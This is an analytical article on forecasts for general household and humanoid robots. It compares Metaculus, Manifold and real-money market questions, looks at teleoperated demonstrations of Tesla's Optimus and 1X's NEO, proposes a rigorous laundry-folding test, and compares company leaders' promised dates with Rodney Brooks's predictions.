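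Small differences in the conditions could explain some of it. Another likely reason is that a few large bets can hold a Manifold price in place. One trader left a standing order for up to Ṁ10,000 of "yes" shares at 46% (Ṁ stands for mana, Manifold's play money). To push the price below 46%, other traders would have to buy about 21,700 "no" shares at Ṁ0.54 each, for a total of about Ṁ11,700 (new users get Ṁ1,000). At another point, someone offered Ṁ5,000 for "no" shares at 55%, which would keep the price from rising above 55% until the order was filled.

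The four-year wait also weakens the incentive to bet. If a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, a "yes" share that costs Ṁ0.49 is worth Ṁ0.60 to them on average, a gain of 22%. But that is only about 5% a year, and the trader could probably earn more by betting on next month's news. One trader who felt "quite confident" stopped buying because they didn't have enough mana.

An advantage of play money is that people will bet it on a question this distant. The Manifold market had 640 traders, about twelve times the number of people who had answered the question on Metaculus. But a trader with a large balance may be good at forecasting elections or tennis rather than robotics, and losing play money has no consequences outside the site.

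### Price, safety and sales

Other Metaculus questions each focus on a narrower hurdle. *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a machine that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) sets a price limit of $1,000 in 2022 dollars. *When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers?* (2021) is about getting Tesla's humanoid, now called Optimus, to ordinary buyers.

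In Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, users predict when robots will be able to assemble a computer. The robot in Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) must "reliably and safely change an infant human diaper unassisted". Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers sales of humanoids for domestic tasks.

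The table gives the latest forecast for each, with the middle half of the combined distribution in brackets where the site showed it.

| Event | Site | Forecast | People | Date read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | 53 | October 2025 |
| The same, before 2030 | Manifold | 49% | 640 | December 2025 |
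| General-purpose robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 before 2030 | Metaculus | 74% | 112 | July 2026 |
| US consumers can get a Tesla robot | Metaculus | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) | 161 | October 2025 |
| Commercially available robot can build a personal computer on its own | Metaculus | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| General-purpose manipulator costs under $1,000 (2022 dollars) | Metaculus | July 2032 | 33 | November 2025 |
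| Robot that changes nappies unassisted is on sale to the public | Metaculus | July 2041 (November 2033 to September 2061) | 18 | November 2025 |
| Humanoids sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031 | Metaculus | 3.47 million | 23 | October 2025 |

The $20,000 question stood at about 45% in October 2025, so the forecasts in the older rows may also have changed a good deal since they were recorded.

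Price looks like the easiest requirement to meet. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO, a humanoid from 1X meant to unload dishwashers and water plants. Its price is one dollar over the Metaculus limit, and it still needs human help with its chores. Metaculus users point out that many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, and they expect Chinese mass production to lower prices further. Their main doubt is whether a robot can learn complex tasks without a person controlling it remotely. They also list uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason for a higher probability, presumably because a weak robot might satisfy a loose reading of "capable of learning new tasks".

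Doing many chores reliably takes longer than doing one. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a selection of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts last updated in June 2026, gives an 84% chance that robots will fold laundry for consumers by January 2031 and an 81% chance that a robot will pass the Coffee Test, which requires entering an unfamiliar home and making a cup of coffee, by the end of 2028. Both figures are far above the 49% for a general household robot, which is about six months older. If five chores each had an 84% chance and were independent, the chance of all five would be 42%. They aren't independent, because a better robot model would help with all of them, but requiring five successes still lowers the odds.

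Building a computer comes fairly early because its parts are standardised and the robot can work at a table. Forecasters expect handling several components with millimetre precision to cause the main delay. Furniture is less uniform. On Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*, 55 traders gave a 40% chance in November 2025, though the rules refer to what robots can do in December 2030, almost a year after the deadline in the title.

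The median forecast for the nappy-changing robot is nine years later than the one for the household robot. A dropped plate costs a few dollars, but a robot that grips a baby too hard could do serious harm, so a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable. The nappy-changing robot also has to be on sale to the public, whereas the household robot only has to exist. A company could have a working machine for years before it was willing to sell one, so dexterity probably explains only part of the nine-year gap. The middle half of the forecast runs from 2033 to 2061, which suggests that forecasters are very uncertain. The experts surveyed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues also ranked physical childcare last among household chores, partly for social reasons.

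Sales are the only hurdle in the table that depends on factories and household budgets as much as on what the robot can do. The forecast of 3.47 million domestic humanoids looks too high. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects shipments of all humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant annual rate, they would total about 2.4 million over the five years. Most of the early ones would go to industry, with warehousing, car-making and other manufacturing accounting for 72% of installations by 2027 in a projection cited by the bank. Fortune calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story". Even if a quarter of the 2.4 million went to homes, households would have only 600,000.

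The bank could be wrong, but Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies can't meet a sudden rise in demand by copying robots like software, because robots are physical objects. An earlier version of the sales question, which closed in November 2024, had a median of 4.7 million and a middle half from 1.6 million to 11.3 million. The current version also has a flaw, because it is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2029, a year before the sales period ends.

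### Questions with few forecasters

On the statistics dashboard for its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Metaculus describes a question with at least 60 forecasters as well populated and gives a site median of 27. The Tesla and $20,000 questions meet that threshold, and the household robot question falls just short with 53. The questions on nappies, computers and domestic sales each have fewer than 27.

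When few people answer a question, a handful of them can move the median by years, and it can go stale if few new forecasters arrive. In October 2024, Metaculus showed 17 forecasters and a median of June 2040 for the nappy robot. A year later, it showed 18 forecasters and a median of July 2041. With only one new forecaster, that shift is weak evidence about when the robot will arrive. A small group isn't necessarily wrong, though, and Metaculus users who answer an obscure robotics question may know more than average.

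In December 2026, *Questions by exmateriae* listed a median forecast of August 2032, from only 16 forecasters, for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own. Building a house includes wiring it, and the AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI wave gave a median of 2040 for wiring. The forecasters had seen three more years of progress, which might justify an earlier date. Still, it's odd that their median for building a house is the same month that Metaculus users had given a year earlier for a robot that can clean a house.

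exmateriae is the username of Yann Rivière, who wrote both of Epoch AI's robotics reviews with Denain. He also wrote the question about house-building, and he forecasts professionally for Metaculus. When so few people are active on a subject, forecasts and expert reviews are less independent than they look. Metaculus users even list *Where Autonomy Works* among the factors behind one of their employment forecasts.

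### Real money on Tesla's humanoid

The humanoid contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket concern when Tesla will release Optimus, not how well the robot does housework. In June 2026, Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* listed a 17% chance on Kalshi of a release by the end of the year, and ClearMarket's *Will Tesla release Optimus by June 30, 2026?* listed a 15% chance on Polymarket. These prices fit reasonably well with the Metaculus forecast from the previous autumn, which gave a 25% chance by July 2027. Elon Musk was aiming for public sales by the end of 2027.

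Polymarket's contract counts Optimus as released once Tesla opens a checkout or takes paid preorders or deposits from the general public, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket. The contract could pay out before anyone has received a robot. Factory use, pilot schemes and free waiting lists don't count. Kalshi's rule covers Optimus "or another humanoid robot" but names Tesla as the source that verifies the outcome, so it presumably doesn't include humanoids from other companies. Kalshi also bans anyone with material inside information from trading, which excludes the people who know most about the launch.

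Very little real money was at stake in Polymarket's December contract, so traders had less reason to be careful. It had attracted 104 traders and about $6,000, or less than $60 per trader. With only $1,455 of liquidity, one person could have moved the price. The contract for the end of June had attracted $92,000, but by the time it stood at 1.4%, the deadline was close and little was left to forecast. The play-money market on household robots is probably more informative than the December contract because more people have taken part in it.

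### Manual jobs in the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in 2026 to forecast American employment up to 2035. The participants include five Pro Forecasters, who must explain their answers. Metaculus chose them for their accuracy on at least 75 scored questions. Metaculus will use official employment statistics to resolve the questions, so the forecasts are about adoption and demand for workers, and only indirectly about what robots can do.

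These are the forecasts from 5 December 2026 for changes in employment since 2025, with software developers for comparison:

| Occupation | Median for 2030 | Median for 2035 | Middle half for 2035 | Forecasters for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | +2.5% | −0.7% | −16% to +12% | 48 |
| Restaurant servers | +1.0% | −1.8% | −14% to +12% | 52 |
| Janitors and cleaners | −2.1% | −2.8% | −17% to +7% | 52 |
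| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −23% to +7% | 49 |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −32% to +5% | 61 |

Forecasters expect software developers to lose a larger share of jobs than any of the four manual groups. Labourers and movers, who include warehouse workers, come closest. The Hub's forecasters expect robots to start replacing more warehouse workers by 2035, although exposure studies rate warehouse work as fairly safe. The forecasters are far from sure, and for every occupation in the table, the middle half of the forecast includes both job losses and job growth.

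The Pro Forecasters disagree about how soon warehouse robots will be ready. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids still experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy and lack dexterity, but he sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures.

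Rivière points out that replacing 7 million workers would take a lot of robots. At Bank of America's figure of 1.2 million humanoids a year, replacing them one for one would take nearly six years, even if every robot went to this work. Other kinds of robots, or humanoids that work through the night, could speed this up. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* also expect leasing to let companies avoid paying the full purchase price.

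Metzger writes in Metaculus' *Construction Workers* that there is "a good chance" that robots will be able to do all the construction jobs it covers by 2035, but the median forecast for construction employment in that year is almost unchanged from 2025. One reason, which some LEAP panelists also gave, is that an AI boom would need new buildings. Rivière adds that chatbots may help some householders do without an electrician or plumber, but expects this to matter much less than robotics.

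Metzger thinks cleaning robots aren't quite ready and will spread slowly even when they are. Forecasters on Metaculus' question *What will the percent change in people employed as janitors and cleaners* think domestic cleaners are less likely to be replaced than janitors, who often work in standardised buildings that suit robots better. This matches the humanoid projections, in which robots reach workplaces before homes.

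Cleaning jobs could also disappear without any robots. In Metaculus' *Janitors and Cleaners*, Saloky points to remote work, which leaves offices emptier, and to households that might cancel their cleaner if a member loses a white-collar job to AI. If employment among cleaners has fallen by 3% in 2035, the forecast will score well whether robots or office closures caused the decline.

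## Teleoperation, staged demonstrations and the wording of forecasting questions

Official statistics will resolve the questions about employment, but no agency collects statistics on robot tasks such as folding shirts. For most robotics questions, the main evidence is a video from the company that built the robot. A video can show that a robot did a task once, but it rarely shows who was controlling the robot, how many attempts failed first, or whether the robot could do the same task in another room.

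### What a video can leave out

*Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) describes three ways to get a robot to do a task. The robot can act autonomously, repeat a programmed sequence of movements, or be operated remotely by a person, and these can look identical on film.

Even when a robot acts autonomously, the company chooses which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds one time in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, much faster than Holson expected. But Rivière and Denain put the robot's average reliability on these tasks at about 52%, and Holson thinks it might fail with a different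 table, lamp or sock.

Companies also change the playback speed. Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying videos that ran up to ten times faster than real time. One video of a robot putting earphones in their case varied so much in speed that Rivière and Denain could only guess how slow the robot was.

People often do part of the work before filming or between steps. Physical Intelligence's robots could fold a dress shirt only if someone had already buttoned it. In a furniture demonstration at Berkeley, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot. An hour-long uncut video of a Figure humanoid sorting packages is much better evidence than most demonstrations, but it shows only one conveyor belt.

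### Optimus and NEO

In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot with the caption "Optimus folds a shirt". About 30 minutes later, he added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, according to The Independent's *Musk’s video of Tesla robot folding shirts*. Viewers had spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. New Atlas' *Busted* identified it as a telepresence glove, which transmits a person's hand movements to a robot.

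Tesla had also prepared the scene. Musk said in his note that Optimus would eventually manage without "a fixed table with box that has only one shirt". That setup would have made the task easier even for an autonomous robot, which would not have needed to find the shirt or pull it out of a heap.

On 10 October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at an event in Burbank, California. PC Gamer reported that Musk told the guests Optimus was "not a canned video". Bloomberg later reported, citing people familiar with the event, that staff elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions remotely (*Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before, which left too little time to get the software ready. He didn't mention the operators in his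 webcast, although one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human". The investor Gene Munster said the robots had "fooled" him.

A demonstration in front of a live audience can't be edited or sped up, but an operator in another room can still control the robots. The robots did walk autonomously, so there was no simple answer to whether the demonstration was autonomous. A forecasting question has to specify which parts of a task the robot must do without an operator.

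Such incidents also make honest claims harder to believe. In October 2025, Musk said that AI controlled an Optimus robot that was practising kung fu. That December, another Optimus knocked over some water bottles in Miami, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that some viewers thought it was copying an operator taking off a headset. Tesla didn't respond to questions, so it isn't publicly known whether they were right.

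1X was much more open about its operators when it launched NEO in late October 2025. Customers could preorder the robot or rent it for $499 a month, with deliveries due in 2026. Joanna Stern tested NEO for The Wall Street Journal while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her account, in which NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of the tasks in the test autonomously.

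On its order page, *NEO*, 1X promised early owners "basic autonomy". For chores NEO hadn't learned, customers could schedule an employee to supervise it remotely, and the page gave "Laundry" as an example. A household that books the service gets folded clothes, but this doesn't show that a robot can fold laundry on its own.

Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, argues that training NEO on recordings of chores done by remote control will enable it to do them alone. The Daring Fireball post calls this a scam and predicts that NEO will never be autonomous enough to be useful. That seems too harsh, because engineers train many robots on such recordings, but forecasters can't tell from the plan when NEO will stop needing operators.

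Stern's test is also evidence about NEO's body, since the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt even with a person controlling it. Part of the delay may have come from working through a headset, because operators generally can't feel the cloth as they would with their own hands.

The ambiguity continued in 2026. In January, a researcher at 1X said its new model could turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". In July, the company showed new hands and said NEO could build LEGO structures with them, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. But *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relays a WIRED report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the video. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but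 still worked under an operator in a headset.

Weave makes a similar qualification about its newer laundry robot, Isaac 1. The company's FAQ, quoted in Reece (2026), describes the robot as autonomous "by default, with teleoperation assistance when needed", which could mean help with one basket in a hundred or with every other basket.

### Matching a kindergartner at LEGO

At the end of 2024, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026, with 214 forecasters. By autumn 2025, the median was 30 March 2027, with 219 forecasters and the middle half running from April 2025 to January 2030.

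The start of that range had already passed, although the question was still open. Straight-line interpolation puts about 31% of the forecasters' probability before October 2025. Some forecasters had probably not updated old forecasts, and others may have thought that an existing robot would eventually qualify. If no robot had qualified by then, that 31% has to move to later dates, which puts the median near the end of 2028.

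Matching a kindergartner is a much lower standard than the ESPAI survey's, which requires a robot to build any LEGO set. A five-year-old builds small sets, slowly and with mistakes. Comparing a robot with a child is fair only if both get the same set, instructions and help.

This gives a sensible way to judge a partly assisted success. If an operator moves NEO's hands, the test compares an adult with a child, so it shouldn't count. A programmed sequence shouldn't count either, because a child can go on to build a different set. It is harder to judge a case where someone hands the robot a brick it has dropped. Teachers do this for children, so the robot could need the same help and still be at parity, but a stricter judge would reject any intervention, so two people could disagree even about an honest video.

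Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece LEGO set and build it* avoids this dispute by banning human intervention. The robot must finish in one continuous attempt, without teleoperation or programming for that set, and the set must be previously unreleased, which makes it hard to rehearse. However, the rules accept a manufacturer's video as proof, which is risky, as the Optimus shirt video shows. The market's four traders put the date at June 2034, but this seems to be an average raised by a few very late years. Their cumulative probability passes 50% in 2029.

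### The same achievement under different rules

The table compares two Manifold questions with the ESPAI laundry task, Epoch AI's laundry rating and a test that Sunday ran on its own robot, Memo.

| Standard | Human help | Attempts and success rate | Setting | Speed | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI laundry task | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | As fast as shop staff | Nobody, since it is a survey item |
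| Manifold household robot | Failure if a person has to fix an error | No set number of attempts, at most 5% failures | Varied homes | Up to 5 times a person's time | The question's creator, using independent evidence |
| Manifold LEGO | None | One success | Unreleased set, any place | No limit | The market's resolver, who may rely on the maker's video |
| Epoch AI laundry rating | None | "Reasonable reliability" | Lab is enough for the middle rating | Up to 10 times slower | Two reviewers, mostly using company data |
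| Sunday's laundry test | None | 785 attempts, 99.1% success | Unseen homes | No limit | Sunday's annotators |

Questions also differ in how much practice they allow. Manifold's question on IKEA furniture accepts a robot trained specifically for the task, even one that doesn't need the printed instructions. Rivière and Denain rule out training on the model of furniture the robot has to build. A robot that had learned to build 50 popular items might therefore meet Manifold's criteria but not Rivière and Denain's.

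In the Metaculus question on nappies, "unassisted" rules out an operator, but "reliably and safely" has no numerical threshold. Another Metaculus question, on general AI, includes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. According to the Longterm Wiki, one well-designed demonstration is enough for that part. This is reasonable for a long conversation, because the judges can ask hundreds of different things, but a robot folding one shirt provides a much smaller sample of what it can do.

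### Had robots folded laundry by February 2026?

Rivière and Denain assess robots on four criteria: reliability (how often a robot succeeds and how it fails), speed relative to a person, cost (including practical constraints on running the robot), and transfer (whether a skill carries over to new objects and places). They advise readers not to assume transfer unless a company has demonstrated it.

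Their laundry task includes T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters, folded well enough to satisfy an average person. The evidence behind their "validated in lab" rating supports opposite answers to more specific questions:

| What the question requires | Evidence | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| 99% success on towels for paying customers | DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks | Yes |
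| 90% success on T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence reported 95% | Yes |
| 90% success on harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence reported 75% | No |
| Folding unfamiliar items in a new home | A Physical Intelligence model could fold 50 | Yes |
| Folding an inside-out T-shirt in ten times a person's time | The robot took about twenty times as long | No |
| A commercial service for all basic clothing | Nobody offered one | No |

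Answers would differ further if the questions specified a price. Figure's towel-folding humanoid cost $130,000, while Rivière and Denain thought a large consumer market might open at about $20,000 for a robot that could fold and clean with more than 90% reliability.

Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026) provides much stronger evidence of transfer. Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments in homes it had not trained in. Sunday fixed the scoring rules beforehand, had a second annotator review each grade and published the videos. The garments ranged from size XXS to 8XL but didn't include socks or underwear.

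Sunday judged neatness separately from success. Memo completed the fold in 99.1% of attempts, but earned at least four stars out of five in about 97% and folded perfectly in 73%. The annotators worked for the company. Sunday broke down the results by garment, starting position and bed-sheet colour but not by home, so the summary figures don't show whether the seven failures were spread across many homes or concentrated in one.

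Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, about as long as NEO took when a human operated it. That is probably far too slow to meet the ESPAI standard.

### A laundry question that two strangers would settle alike

"Robots can fold laundry" could become this question: "Will any robot pass the following test by 31 December 2028?"

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The tester chooses ten occupied homes. The company has no recordings from them and learns the addresses on the day. | The company can't rehearse or prepare a table. |
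| In each home, the robot gets a heap of 20 clean, dry items from the household: six T-shirts, four pairs of trousers (two of them jeans), four sweaters, four towels and two pairs of shorts. | A company can't pass with towels alone. Socks are left out because people usually pair them. |
| Nobody touches the robot or the laundry, or directs the robot, until it finishes. If anyone does, that item and all later ones in that home count as failures. | Judges don't have to decide how much help is too much. |
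| The robot has no internet or phone connection. A computer in the home may run its software. | This excludes distant operators without relying on the company's word. |
| A fold counts if matching edges are within 5 cm of each other, nothing sticks out by more than 5 cm and the item stays folded when the tester lifts the stack. | Judges can use a ruler instead of their taste. |
| At least 190 of the 200 folds count, including at least 16 in each home. | One lucky success isn't enough, and good results elsewhere can't hide a disastrous home. |
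| The robot finishes each home within an hour. | Three minutes per item is slow but useful, and the test can't drag on all day. |
| The company announces each test beforehand and can take it at most twice a year. | It can't fail many times in private and publish the one success. |
| A university or testing laboratory with no financial interest in the result supervises the test, then publishes uncut video and every score. | Outsiders can check the result, and the company doesn't grade itself. |

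The threshold of 190 separates good robots from mediocre ones fairly well. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of reaching it, while a robot that succeeds 98% of the time will almost always reach it. A shorter test would be much less reliable. For example, the 90% robot has a 12% chance of folding 20 items in a row correctly.

The ban on internet connections is the most debatable condition, because it excludes autonomous robots that rely on distant computers. But it isn't impossible to meet. Stern tested another startup's folding robot in her own home, and its model ran on a laptop. The robot was slow and needed a lot of setup, but it folded shirts autonomously in a place that was new to it. An alternative would be to put an inspector in the company's control room, though outsiders would then have to trust that the company had no other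 control room.

The question is about whether a laundry robot is feasible, so it sets no price limit and doesn't require a humanoid. A question about availability should also require that customers can buy the same robot, at a stated price, on the day of the test.

If no robot has passed the test by the deadline, the question resolves as "no", even if nobody has run the test. This rule makes the question easy to settle, but forecasters must also estimate whether anyone will pay for ten home visits, not only whether a robot could pass. A second question, on whether any laboratory will run the test by the same date, would help to separate the two estimates. A large enough prize for passing would make it much less likely that a capable robot goes untested.

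## Dates given by robot company leaders, and Rodney Brooks's predictions against them

Company leaders often name a date for a robot without saying what would count as success. Elon Musk has given many dates for Tesla's Optimus, and several have already passed. Rodney Brooks, who has been building humanoids since 1992, has published his own predicted dates since 2018, and most are much later than the company leaders' dates.

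For each promise whose deadline has passed, the slip is the number of months from the last day of the promised period to the day the event happened. If the event hasn't happened, the slip is counted to the company's new date or, if it hasn't given one, to the day it admitted the failure.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

At a Tesla event in August 2021, Musk said the company would "probably have a prototype" of a humanoid robot "sometime next year", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Swaps Year-Away Robotaxis for Year-Away Humanoid Robot*. Tesla showed a walking prototype in September 2022, within the time he had predicted.

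His promises about useful work and sales have gone much worse. In April 2024, he said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025 (Fortune, 2024). By July he had moved both dates back a year. In January 2025, he told investors that Tesla planned internally to build about 10,000 robots that year. He thought that was unlikely but expected several thousand, and was "confident they will do useful things" (Electrek, 2025). A year later, Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) quoted him as saying that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way".

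| Promise made | Promise | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 | None |
| April 2024 | Optimus at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Musk said in January 2026 that it was not in material use | Missed by at least 13 months |
| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies begin in 2025 | Musk moved the date to 2026, then to about the end of 2027 | Moved by 24 months |
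| January 2025 | Several thousand useful robots by the end of 2025 | Musk moved significant production to about the end of 2026 | Moved by 12 months |
| January 2026 | Third version unveiled by the end of March | Musk moved it to about the middle of the year | Moved by about 3 months |
| January 2026 | Production starts before the end of 2026 | Tesla announced in October that it had started | None |

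The factory promise could also count as kept, but only on a loose reading. In June 2024, Tesla said that two Optimus robots were "performing tasks in the factory autonomously", far fewer than the thousand or more that Musk told shareholders to expect in 2025. In 2026, Musk still maintained that the robots had done some basic tasks.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many robots it built that year. Fast Company Middle East cites two people in the supply chain who said Tesla had built close to 1,000 before production stopped, while Electrek found no evidence that it had built even hundreds. Even 1,000 would be only a tenth of Tesla's internal plan.

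Deliveries to other companies have the clearest history, because Musk has given three dates for them. In April 2024 they were due in 20 months, and in October 2026 they were due in 14, so the wait fell by six months in two and a half years. If the date keeps slipping at that rate (24 months of delay in 30 months), deliveries will begin in about August 2032. But half of the delay came within three months in 2024. At the slower rate since then (12 months of delay in 27 months), they will begin in about November 2028. Three dates are too few to show which rate is right, and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024. Still, anyone who uses the end of 2027 as a median is assuming that Musk's dates have stopped slipping.

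Musk has become more cautious. In January 2026 he warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow", according to Fortune (2026). In April he refused to give a production target for the year because, he said, production "will move as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" of 10,000 (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026). Even if each part had a one in 10,000 chance of holding up the line in a given month, independently of the others, only about 37% of months would pass without a hold-up. Company dates tend to be too early, perhaps because planners assume that every part will arrive on time.

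On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that production of Optimus had begun in Fremont, California. Musk had forecast a start in late July or August, so any slip was less than two months. The line should eventually make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or sales, and left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

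Optimus still has basic problems. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk wants to be sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Musk also agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main hardware problem. Its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

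Musk had been aiming to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. In October he gave the same date for deliveries to other companies, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. This is a less demanding target, because a factory's needs are much easier to meet than a household's. He also promised that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, so it is due by about 21 December 2026.

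### Dates from other companies

Other leaders have given fewer dates, and most of those are still in the future. Bernt Børnich's company, 1X, promised to deliver its NEO robot in 2026 and had it on sale by October. It seems to have kept its promise, since it had told customers to expect remote operators. The more important date for forecasters is when NEO will no longer need a remote operator.

Brett Adcock, the head of Figure, has published a "master plan" whose first phase is to build a complete humanoid, have it handle objects as people do and put it to work. Brooks quotes this phase in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. The steps have no dates, so it is impossible to tell whether Figure is late.

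In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median forecast for robots that can run a household on their own. That is only about two years earlier than the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot.

In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem" and said they were less than five years away, according to Scientific American. That would mean they arrive before March 2030.

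Company leaders disagreed most widely in August 2026. David Reger, head of the German company Neura Robotics, said that robots would take over "every physical task" within two to five years, with "no exceptions", according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Wang Xingxing, head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, predicted that the field's breakthrough would come in two to ten years.

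Reger and Wang both gave ranges that start in 2028, but for different events. Wang predicted a breakthrough, which normally comes years before the products that depend on it, while Reger predicted the end of the process, when all physical work is automated. If Wang's breakthrough came in 2032, the middle of his range, it would be a year after the latest date Reger gave.

A single task that robots can't do by August 2031 would be enough to refute Reger's claim. Changing a nappy and wiring a new home are good candidates, since the median forecasts for both are around 2040.

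Some company heads are sceptical. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that was one of Apple's best-known failures, in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story that Brooks cites. Brooks also mentions an unnamed chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than five times the worldwide shipments that Bank of America's forecast implies for 2026 to 2030.

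### Brooks's predictions and his marks

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He gave most of them as "no earlier than" a year, some as "by" a year, and a few as "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. These are the entries about robots, with the marks he had given them by July 2026:

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's mark |
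|---|---|---|
| A robot navigates almost any American home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, product dates "in real danger" |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment 2028 | No plausible demonstration, deployment date called correct early |
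| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Called correct early |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands that people exist as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

In July 2026, Brooks marked two of these predictions as correct 18 months before their dates. He had seen no robot that could reliably help an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed. Food-delivery robots don't count as delivering packages to the door, because someone loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator deals with problems.

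None of Brooks's predictions in the table has turned out to be too pessimistic, but this is weaker evidence of his skill than it looks, because slow progress can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every robot would have the same perfect record so far. Only slow progress can make Musk's promises wrong, so a decade of it will favour Brooks whether or not he chose his years well. Only the prediction about hands has both a first and a last year, so it will be the best test of Brooks's judgement about robots.

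Brooks evidently treats the other years as rough guesses at arrival dates as well as lower limits. He says the home-robot dates are in danger because nobody has demonstrated the ability in a lab, yet "no earlier than 2030" would still be correct if the robot arrived late. Judging his dates as guesses, he says in his scorecards that he has been slightly too optimistic.

Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the promised event but rely on people behind the scenes. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which get advice from remote staff when they are stuck and need gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. The category is useful for robots such as NEO, but it gives Brooks a lot of freedom in grading his own forecasts. He can count a service as undelivered because people still help it, even if customers are satisfied.

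### Brooks's prediction for the next ten years

In March 2025, Brooks made new predictions for the decade up to 1 January 2036. On humanoids, he predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near, unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism.

Brooks's prediction is hard to prove wrong because "pathetic" has no threshold, and he allows that robot hands in commercial use may improve markedly and still deserve the word. He is more specific in his September 2025 essay, where he writes that we are more than ten years from "the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots even with minimal dexterity", which means after September 2035. This directly contradicts Huang and Reger. It would also contradict Musk if Tesla's first customers made money from their robots.

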